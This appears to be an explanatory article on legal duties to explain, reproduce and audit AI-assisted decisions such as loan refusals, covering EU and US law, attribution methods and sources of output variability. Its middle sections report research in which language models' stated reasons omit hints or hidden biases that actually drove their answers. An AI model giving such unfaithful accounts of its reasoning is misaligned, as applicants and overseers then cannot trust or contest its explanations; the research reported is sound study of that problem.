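# Human oversight of AI-assisted decisions: explanation, reproduction, audit trails and the limits on sending data to outside model providers

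## How a regulated decision passes through an outside AI model

Human oversight of AI-assisted decisions means the legal duties and working practices that keep an organisation answerable for a decision when a computer model has supplied part of the judgement. Banks refuse loans, hospitals rank emergency patients, drug makers sift reports of side effects, and public offices grant or stop benefits. All of them must explain the result to someone, usually the person concerned and an authority that can ask how it was reached. Automated scoring is decades old, but since about 2023 many organisations have used large language models, programs that take in text and write text in reply, for some of the reading and judging. Few of these organisations own the model they use, and the rest rent access from the company that runs it, so they send a person's file to that company's computers and receive a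 judgement back.

### One loan application

Suppose a woman asks a consumer lender for €15,000 to replace her roof. The lender asks for six months of bank statements, which she uploads as PDF files, and its software converts them to plain text. The text includes her salary, rent and card payments, but also pharmacy bills, a trade union subscription and the names of friends who paid her back for dinner. The *case data* is whatever the lender puts into the model about her.

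The software next assembles a *prompt*, the complete text that the model will receive. It begins with instructions from the lender's staff, which are the same for every applicant. They ask for a summary of income, fixed costs and signs of financial trouble, and then for a risk rating of low, medium or high. The text of the statements follows. The software sends the prompt to a data centre, possibly in another country. Encryption protects the prompt only on the way there. The machines at the data centre decrypt it, because in an ordinary commercial service the model can work only on readable text.

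Seconds later the model returns a two-paragraph summary and the rating "high". The lender's software takes only the rating from this response and passes it, along with income, existing debts and repayment history, to the lender's own scoring formula, a table of points that staff drew up years ago. The applicant scores 540 points, below the cut-off of 580. A loan officer opens the case and sees the summary, the rating and the score on one screen, with the original statements two clicks away. The officer signs the refusal, and the lender sends the applicant a letter the next morning.

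The lender is the *decision-maker*, the organisation that takes the decision and answers for it. The *model provider* is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, and the applicant is the *affected person*. A supervisor or an auditor may also review the decision years later, and has to work from whatever records exist. For Irish lenders using high-risk AI, the supervisor is the Central Bank of Ireland, according to the law firm William Fry's note *High-Risk AI In Financial Services* (2026). Each party knows only part of what happened. The applicant has only a letter. The lender has the statements and the final decision but cannot look inside the model, and the model provider ran the computation but never learns how the lender used the rating.

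### What the model does with the statements

A language model is a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The developer sets the weights by training the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and the training program adjusts them slightly after each error. The developer then trains the model further on answers that people or other programs have judged to be good. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, so it does not learn anything lasting from processing the applicant's file.

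Before the calculation starts, software cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. From the whole sequence so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 of them or more, as a candidate for what comes next. The scores become probabilities, the program picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again, until it picks a marker that ends the answer. The random picking is called *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly it favours the top candidates. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of that token is

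$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the scores for the rating token are 0 for "low", 2.0 for "medium" and 1.6 for "high", with every other token negligible. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 7.5%, 55.4% and 37.1%. At a temperature of 0.5, "medium" rises to 68% and "high" falls to 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "medium" approaches 100%, though in practice a temperature of zero still does not guarantee identical answers. On these made-up figures, the "high" that went into the applicant's score at a temperature of 1 was less likely than "medium", and the officer could not have learned this from the two-paragraph summary. The model generates the summary the same way as the rating, one token at a time. It does not look up a lending rule and apply it. If the lender puts a rule in the prompt, the model uses it only as more text in the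 calculation.

The lender reaches the model through an *API* (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests from one computer to another. Each request contains the model version, the prompt and, where the provider allows it, settings such as the temperature. The provider sends back text. The weights stay on the provider's servers, partly because they are its most valuable trade secret and partly because the largest models need racks of specialised chips that few lenders would buy. The lender therefore cannot inspect the inside of the model or keep a copy for a future inquiry, but it can keep the text it sent and received. Some developers publish their weights, and an organisation that runs one of these *open-weight* models on its own machines can both inspect the model and keep a copy.

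### Whose data, and what the law asks of the decision

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *personal data* means any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The bank statements qualify, and would even if the lender replaced the applicant's name with a code, because the lender can link the code back to her.

A *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here the controller is the lender, which stays responsible to the applicant even when another organisation's computers process the data.

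A *processor* handles personal data for the controller, under a contract and on the controller's instructions. Model providers are usually processors for their business customers. If the provider used the statements for its own purposes, such as training its next model, it would become a controller for that use.

EU lawmakers are reworking parts of the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says the position that member states agreed on 21 October would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on *pseudonymised* data, where codes replace names. The same record could be personal data for a controller and its processors, but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This would do little for the lender, because the record would still be personal data for a model provider acting as its processor. The proposal is also not law. The Brussels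 Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that negotiations were to start only once the European Parliament had settled its own position.

The refusal is subject to several legal demands. The applicant can ask the lender to explain why it refused her. A supervisor may want the lender to reproduce the result by running the case again and getting the same outcome. The lender must keep records that allow someone else to reconstruct the decision. A competent person must oversee the system and be able to overrule it. Data protection and confidentiality law limits which case data the lender may send to the model provider, and to which countries. These demands come from several bodies of law, including banking, medical and pharmaceutical rules, and many already apply.

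### Which decisions count as high-risk

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems. A system can become high-risk through Annex I, a list of EU product laws, if it is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. Many medical devices qualify this way. A system can also become high-risk through its use. *Annex III*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, is a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The listed uses include filtering job applications, judging eligibility for public benefits and healthcare, pricing life and health insurance, triaging emergency patients and helping to examine asylum claims. Lenders come under point 5(b), which covers systems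 for evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or establishing their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. Annex III has no entry for developing or manufacturing medicines, so a drug maker's duties come mainly from pharmaceutical law.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so the lender's tool does not avoid high-risk status just because a human makes the final decision. Human oversight is a duty that follows from that status. The Act exempts tools that perform a merely preparatory task, such as indexing files or pointing an official to the relevant legal provisions. But the Commission does not consider a tool preparatory if it produces a recommendation or an evaluation of the particular case, and a rating of "high" is an evaluation. The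 exemption also excludes systems that profile people, for instance by automatically assessing someone's economic situation from personal data, which fairly describes the risk rating.

Taking the summary from one model and the rating from another would not help either, because the European Commission treats several AI systems as one where their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The lender's points table may not be an AI system, since arithmetic that staff wrote by hand need not meet the Act's definition, but the model's rating is enough on its own.

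Some of the boundaries in the European Commission's draft guidelines look odd. The draft excludes from the high-risk category tools used mainly to spot forged bank statements and tools that only set the price of a loan. It also leaves out loans for leisure and travel, on the ground that they are not essential services. The same software would then be high-risk when it processes bank statements for a roof loan but not for a holiday loan, although a lender that used it for both would have a high-risk system. These boundaries could still change, since the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even the final guidelines will not be binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

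The lender probably has more duties under the Act than it expects. It is certainly a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. But it may also be a provider, a term that covers more than the company that runs the model. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use, and a "downstream provider" can build on a model that another company supplies by contract. A lender that writes the prompts and connects such a model to its credit process fits that description. The European Commission also warns deployers that they take on a provider's obligations if they use a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose it did not have before.

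A lender in that position has to document a system whose core it cannot inspect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, partly addresses this by requiring the lender and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the lender needs to comply. Legal 500 puts the maximum fine for a breach at €15 million or 3% of turnover. Separately, when a customer turns an AI system to high-risk use, the original provider must hand over documentation unless it had clearly ruled out that use. The lender therefore has reason to check the terms of service before it starts using a model.

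### When the high-risk duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Legislators said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The new dates are fixed, so a further delay in the standards would not by itself postpone them.

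If a system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The European Union applies this test by type and model, so once one unit is lawfully on the market before the date, later units of the same design share the exemption. High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

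Critics attacked this rule while the amendment was still being negotiated. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quoted Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, warning that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and saw it as an incentive to rush the riskiest systems to market.

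The loophole may be narrower for tools built on rented models. The exemption lasts only until a tool's design changes significantly, and model providers replace and retire their models on their own schedule. A lender that went live in 2026 will probably have to move to a successor model within a few years. The regulation's recital on the exemption gives no example of a significant change, and it remains open whether a forced change of the underlying model would count as one. A lender that relies on the exemption therefore risks losing it when it has to change models.

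## What counts as an explanation of a decision

The woman whose roof loan the lender refused can already ask why, without waiting until December 2027. European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. It is less clear what would count as an answer. People use "explanation" for at least four different things, and a lender can supply one of them in full without helping the applicant understand why she was refused.

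| What people call an explanation | In the roof-loan case | Who mainly needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reasons given to the person | "Your debts are high for your income, and you missed a payment in March" | The applicant, to correct an error, improve her position or contest the refusal |
| The general logic of the system | A model rates the bank statements, a points table combines the rating with income, debts and repayment history, and the cut-off is 580 | The supervisor and the auditor, and in simpler form the applicant |
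| The cause of the output inside the model | Whatever in the statements, and in the calculation, made the rating "high" and not "medium" | Engineers who test the model, and anyone investigating discrimination |
| The justification of the decision | The facts are true, and the lender's policy and the law allow a refusal on those facts | The loan officer before signing, and a court or complaints body afterwards |

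An explanation can correctly state the justification for a decision, or the general logic of the system, without giving the decision's actual cause. Suppose the applicant's trade union subscription raised the rating to "high". That would be the cause, but no lender would offer it as a justification. The refusal might still be justified because her debts exceed the lender's limit. A letter that cited only the debts would then give a sound justification but a false account of what happened. Even a flawless description of the general logic would not tell her why her file scored 540.

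An *explanation* required by law or in practice is always an account, for a particular audience, of why a specific decision came out as it did. The law has mostly focused on explanations for the applicant.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019.

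The company had told CK almost nothing useful. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Worse, the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, although the operator had turned her down as a bad risk. When she tried to enforce the 2019 decision, the city of Vienna replied that the company had already done enough. A Vienna court then appointed an expert, who thought the company owed her at least the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

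Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the particular result. So the applicant can ask for an accurate account of her own case, rather than a general description of credit scoring. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real profile differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

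A bare formula fails this test even when secrecy is not an issue, because the right exists so that people can use their other rights to put their own view and contest the decision. Someone who receives a complex formula, or a description of every processing step, can usually do neither. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, however complex the system is. The person must at least be able to understand which of her data went into the decision. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The corresponding paragraph of the judgment lacks these words, though a duty to explain the procedure requires much of the same information.

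The judges also wrote that, in a profiling case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual* explanation, such as "if you had missed one fewer payment, we would have said yes".

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a business secret. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores the expert had wanted.

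The judgment has two limits for the roof loan. First, the right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and a loan officer signed this refusal. Whether a signature takes a decision out of that category depends on how heavily the decision draws on the score, a question that goes back to the Court's earlier SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). Second, Dun & Bradstreet had a scoring method that it did not want to reveal, whereas the roof lender can describe its own points table but has no method to reveal for the step from bank statements to "high". The Court has not dealt with a controller in that position. The Court's remark about complexity suggests that renting a model and being unable to look inside it would be a poor defence.

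### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The EU AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

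Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The most important case it adds is a decision that a human makes with a model's help, as in the roof loan. The lender would have to tell the applicant that a model rated her statements, that the rating counted toward her score, and what the main grounds for refusal were. The article does not require the lender to explain what inside the model caused the output.

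It is unclear whether the applicant can use this right today. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the postponement of the high-risk duties covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the dates alone it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody has the right yet. The applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring by name, and that lawmakers chose which provisions to postpone and did not include Article 86. The applicant's reading seems slightly better, because it gives the general start date some effect for Article 86. Only a court can settle the question, but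 a careful lender would answer requests for an explanation now.

### The American letter of refusal

The United States has an older and narrower rule. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons, or at least explain how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score or citing internal policy is not enough. The rule applies whether a formula or a person made the decision.

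The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains these requirements in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. An American applicant therefore learns which factors mattered but has no right under this rule to the system's logic.

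The CFPB once took the position, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that creditors may not use complex algorithms, including AI, if doing so prevents them from giving accurate reasons, and that a creditor's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the agency noted that software that estimates after the fact which factors drove a model's output only approximates the model. The creditor must be able to validate those estimates, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

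The agency withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that companies had no strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. These were general reasons, and the agency did not specifically dispute the circular's reasoning on algorithms. The regulation and the commentary stayed in force.

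Banks still have to apply it, as a reader's question in the ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) illustrates. A bank had refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and sufficient income, because it could not tell whether the income would continue. The reader asked whether the bank could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal said no, because that was not the actual reason, and suggested wording about the continuity or stability of income instead.

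The CFPB's April 2026 amendments to Regulation B left the duty unchanged, judging by their stated scope. They removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be discriminatory because of its results, even without intent. They also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule's summary, in *12 CFR Part 1002* (CFPB, 2026), covers only these three subjects and does not mention refusal notices. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reported a new "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms, but the contents it describes match the withdrawn circular so closely that the number may be a slip for 2022-03.

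States are adding their own duties. Colorado's law on automated decisions requires companies to send further disclosures within 30 days of an adverse outcome, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Lenders may use the federal notice for this if it also meets the state's requirements. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though a federal court order restricts enforcement for now.

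The factor that the roof lender's points table scored was the risk rating, "high". If the lender were American, a letter that gave "risk rating: high" as the reason would be barely more informative than "you did not reach our qualifying score", which the regulation rules out. The lender would have to identify what in the statements produced the rating.

### Explaining a score with two inputs

It helps to see first how well explanation works when the whole method is visible. Take a lender that scores applicants with the formula

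$$\text{score} = 500 + 2 \times \text{income (in thousands)} - 40 \times \text{missed payments}$$

and approves anyone with 600 or more. An applicant earns 50,000 and has missed one payment. The score is 500 + 100 − 40 = 560, so the lender refuses.

Two counterfactuals follow. If the applicant had not missed a payment, the score would have been 600 and the lender would have approved the loan. The score would also have been 600 with an income of 70,000 and the missed payment still on record. Anyone who has the formula can check both statements. The first helps only if the record is wrong, because it shows that correcting the error would lead to approval. The second gives a target to an applicant who expects a raise. The lender has to choose which one to put in the letter, because the formula does not determine that.

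The other common method divides the shortfall among the factors using *Shapley values*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to split a group's winnings fairly among its members. The method compares the applicant with a reference applicant, called the baseline. In this example, the baseline has an income of 60,000 and no missed payments, and scores 620. The shortfall to be divided is the 60 points between 620 and the applicant's score of 560.

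Start from the baseline and switch the factors to the applicant's values one at a time. Lowering the income first takes the score from 620 to 600, a change of −20, and adding the missed payment then takes it to 560, a change of −40. In the reverse order, the missed payment takes it from 620 to 580 and the income from 580 to 560, so the changes are the same. The Shapley attribution is −20 for income and −40 for the missed payment. In general, for $n$ factors forming the set $N$, the share of factor $i$ is

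$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when the factors in $S$ have the applicant's values and all others have baseline values. This is simply the average change from switching factor $i$, over all possible orders.

The averaging matters once factors interact. Suppose a missed payment lowers the score by 60 points instead of 40 for anyone earning less than 55,000. The applicant now scores 540, which is 80 below the baseline. Switching income first gives changes of −20 for income and −60 for the missed payment. Switching the missed payment first gives −40 for each. The averages are −30 for income and −50 for the missed payment, which again add up to the full gap.

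The weak point is that the main reason can depend on the baseline. If we use the simple formula to compare the applicant with someone who earns 80,000 and has missed no payments, the gap becomes 100 points, with −60 for income and −40 for the missed payment. Income is now the main reason for the refusal, although neither the applicant nor the formula has changed. The CFPB commentary on Regulation B lets creditors compare an applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed or with the average for all applicants. For an additive formula, this is the same subtraction as the Shapley calculation. If those who just passed earn 60,000 on average and all applicants earn 80,000, a creditor can lawfully list the missed payment first by using the first average, or income first by using the second.

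So even a transparent two-line formula has no single correct explanation. But each possible explanation is exactly true of the formula, and a supervisor can check it with a calculator.

### Why neither method carries over to free text

In the roof-loan case, both methods work for the lender's points table. Suppose a "high" rating scores 50 points less than a "medium" one. With "medium", the applicant would have scored 590, above the cut-off of 580. The counterfactual "With a medium rating we would have approved your loan" is true, but it doesn't help her because she doesn't know what would have made the rating medium.

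To answer that, someone would have to apply the methods to the language model. This is difficult because bank statements have no set list of factors. One could treat each token, each transaction, or a theme such as gambling or medical costs as a factor, and each choice gives a different explanation. There is also no obvious baseline. An income of 60,000 is a sensible reference value, but it is hard to say what a neutral pharmacy bill would be. If one deletes the bill, the running balance no longer adds up, and the rating may change because the document looks tampered with.

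The calculation is also far too large to do exactly. An exact Shapley attribution across 300 transactions requires the model's output for $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Software can estimate the values from a sample of combinations, but that still takes many paid requests for one applicant, using statements with so many missing transactions that no bank would issue them. Rules written for simpler models can fail to account for this. For example, the EU's draft Annex 22 on AI in medicine manufacturing requires feature attribution.

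A counterfactual needs only one changed version of the file, but it is hard to change one thing and nothing else. A higher salary in a bank statement means different balances, perhaps different taxes and, to be believable, different spending. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite loan, job and university applications to make one characteristic at a time more or less prominent. After a second check for unintended changes, they discarded 42% of the characteristics they had planned to test. They also cite Mayne and colleagues (2025), who found that language models cannot reliably produce minimal counterfactuals for their own decisions, because the models change either too much or too little.

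A single run on a changed file proves little, because with sampling the rating could have come out differently on the unchanged file too. An honest counterfactual about a language model therefore compares frequencies, for example "without the March overdraft, the rating was high in 20 runs out of 100 instead of 70". A lender can produce such figures if it pays for the runs. They are much less definite than the one-line answer the two-input formula gives, and they cover only the changes that someone thought of trying.

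### Asking the model for its reasons

One shortcut is to have the model explain itself. The two-paragraph summary in the roof-loan file already explains the decision in part, and the lender could easily add "give your reasons" to the prompt. Many current models also write a long working text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. All of these are *stated reasons*, the reasons a language model writes for its own output. Their *faithfulness* is the degree to which they match what produced the output.

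A model's explanation can be plausible without being faithful, because training rewards reasons that people find convincing, and these may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by removing or changing the model's written working and checking whether its answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four standard tests, which go back to work by Lanham and colleagues in 2023. The tester makes the model answer without its working, inserts a mistake into the working, rephrases it, or replaces it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite the mistake or the filler, the working probably did not determine it.

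The best-known experiment, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), used hints instead. Two models answered multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint in the prompt, such as a user's remark about the likely answer or metadata that contained it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites the study for a rate below 20%, which fits many of the individual hint types but not these averages.

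*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint design on models from several developers and found large differences between them. The models acknowledged hints that exert social pressure, such as a user's stated opinion, less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. Overall faithfulness was 69.7% when a language model judged the answers and 82.6% when a different automatic procedure did. For hints from a user's opinion, the two judges differed by 43 percentage points. The ranking of the models stayed stable, but a single faithfulness percentage, such as the 25% or 39% above, deserves little weight because it depends partly on the judge.

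For the lender, the most relevant variable may be where the influence comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 5,100 samples, each containing a cue about what answer someone would prefer. The cue was either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, and it was either explicit or implicit. All 15 models followed cues without acknowledging them more often when the cue came from a tool. They also did so more often with implicit cues than with explicit ones in 28 of 30 comparisons. Two prompt-based fixes did not reliably close these gaps. Bank statements resemble the cases where the models did worst, because the information comes from a document rather than the user's own words, and whatever it suggests about a person's health, politics or family is implicit. The comparison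 is loose, since a pharmacy bill is not a preference cue, but it suggests that the lender's model may also leave such influences out of its explanations.

The lender apparently can't trust the stated reasons just because the decision looks right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers across models and datasets. But answers with less faithful reasoning tended to be more uncertain, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. If that carries over to lending, the stated reasons would be least dependable in borderline cases, where the model could easily have output "medium" and applicants have most reason to contest the decision.

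All these experiments used test questions or planted cues. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the roof loan, in which seven models acted as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. For each characteristic, they compared a model's decisions on paired versions of the same application differing in that characteristic. They reported the characteristic if it shifted approvals in one direction by a statistically significant amount and the model's reasoning cited it as a ground in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

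They found such effects on loan decisions in all seven models, ranging from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Five models favoured women, three favoured applicants whose files suggested better English, and two favoured a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, the applications differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation. The model's stated reason for rejecting one was the debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, which had the same ratio, on the ground that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it.

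The method has known weaknesses. Some rewritten files may have differed in more ways than intended, and an unmentioned factor can be legitimate. All seven models are also well behind current ones. Still, when the researchers gave one model secret instructions to favour certain applicants, the method detected 85% of the hidden preferences and correctly excluded all those the model had been told to state openly. Training a model to reason at length did not obviously reduce unmentioned biases. In loan decisions, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many as a comparable model without that training.

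A factor's appearance in the text also does not show that it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often mentioned applicants' ethnicity only to dismiss it as irrelevant to the loan. If a provider withholds the model's reasoning, the lender cannot even compare it with the result.

Effects of a few percentage points mean that the unmentioned factor changed nothing for most applicants. The reasons stated in their files may be adequate, but the text looks the same in files where the factor did change the decision.

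### Reasons that someone can check

Perhaps faithfulness is the wrong standard. A judge states the grounds for a judgment, and a higher court examines whether they are true and sufficient in law without knowing what really moved the judge. Loan officers also have moods and prejudices, and lenders have always sent out their reasons without proof that these were the real ones. A reason is useful to an applicant if she can compare it with the evidence. If a refusal letter cites three returned direct debits in March, she can look for them on her bank statement. Her challenge succeeds if there were none, but if there were three and the lender's policy treats that as a ground for refusal, the refusal is justified whatever happened inside the model.

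This is a good argument about justification, which is what matters for many purposes. A doctor who receives a model's suggestion with the relevant lab values can judge the suggestion on those values. A correct suggestion may serve the patient well even if the model reached it for reasons it did not state.

Checkable reasons do much less to prevent unequal treatment. In the pair of applications that differed only in religion, each decision cited a debt-to-income ratio that was accurate, and a reviewer who opened either file alone would have found nothing wrong. The fault appears only when someone compares the two files, which no individual applicant can do. A lender that wants to rely on checkable reasons therefore also has to test its system on paired files, much as Arcuschin and colleagues did. It can run these tests through the ordinary API, without access to the model's weights.

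The law is also too strict for this argument. The European right covers the procedure and principles "actually applied", and the American commentary requires the factors "actually considered or scored". A true statement about the file that played no part in the decision meets neither wording. A fact the model points to can still qualify under Regulation B when a person makes the decision, because the reasons must then relate to the factors that person actually reviewed. If the loan officer reads the statements, finds the returned debits and refuses because of them, the debits are the actual reason, and the model only pointed to the page. This works only if the officer really decides, rather than signing whatever appears on the screen.

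A lender can instead ask the model for facts rather than a risk rating: the number of returned payments, with the date and line of each, and the monthly income, with the entries it comes from. Rules written by the lender's staff then turn those facts into a score. The reasons in the letter now come from the rules, so counterfactuals and Shapley values are exact again, and the applicant can check each fact against her own bank statement. The lender loses whatever the model could have picked up from the statements as a whole, which may have been why it wanted a model. A reviewer can quickly confirm that the three returned payments on the list are real, but still has to read all six months of statements to find out whether the model left out a salary payment.

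## Why the same input can produce different outputs

A supervisor who doubts the refusal of the roof loan may ask the lender to run the application again. The lender sends the same statements and instructions to the same model, but this time the rating is "medium". This can happen even if no one made a mistake. To reproduce a result, the lender has to keep the conditions of the run the same, and it controls only some of them when it rents the model.

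| Source of variation | What changes between two runs | What the lender can do from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | The program picks a different token from the same probabilities | Set the temperature to zero, if the provider allows it |
| Rounding | The last digits of the scores, because of the chip, the number format or the order of additions | Nothing directly, since the provider chooses all three |
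| Batching | The number of other requests on the server, which alters the order of additions | Nothing, unless the provider offers a service that rules this out |
| Retrieved documents | The order in which passages enter the prompt | Fix the order, if the lender's own software does the search |
| Changed model or prompt | The weights, or the instructions around the case data | Freeze its own prompt and request a fixed model version |

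### Random picks

Sampling is the most obvious cause and the easiest to switch off. With the made-up probabilities for the roof loan (7.5% low, 55.4% medium, 37.1% high), two runs of the same file give the same rating only 45% of the time. Software can make the picks repeatable with a *seed*, a number that starts the random number generator at the same point each time. Even with a seed, a different order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers, as *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out.

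The lender can instead set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token, a method called *greedy decoding*. It has to do this before it starts making decisions. If it switches to zero only when the supervisor calls, it will get "medium" every time on these figures, which is repeatable but is not the rating it used.

Greedy decoding leaves nothing to chance, so one would expect identical text. The reason it often fails to appear is arithmetic.

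### How a rounding error changes a word

A computer stores most of a model's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. So $(a+b)+c$ differs from $a+(b+c)$, although the exact sum is 1,238 either way. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example, in which a program added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny, when the sum should have been exactly zero.

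Language models often run in a compact but coarse number format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 still leaves it at 1. In FP32, which uses twice as many bits, both orders give the same answer.

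A model performs billions of such additions for each token, and the errors reach the final scores. They usually don't change which token is selected, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But Yuan and colleagues show a case where one model, answering the same question twice with greedy decoding, produced "know" in one run and "have" in the other. In the first run, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the second, the two were practically tied, with "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The lead in the first run corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the two scores. BF16 can only represent scores between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so the two runs probably differ by a single rounding step.

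Once two runs differ by a word, each continues from a different text, and the outputs can become very different. If the roof lender's model writes its summary before the rating, a different word in the first paragraph can affect the rating at the end. The rating could also change directly if "medium" and "high" are nearly tied.

### Other people's requests

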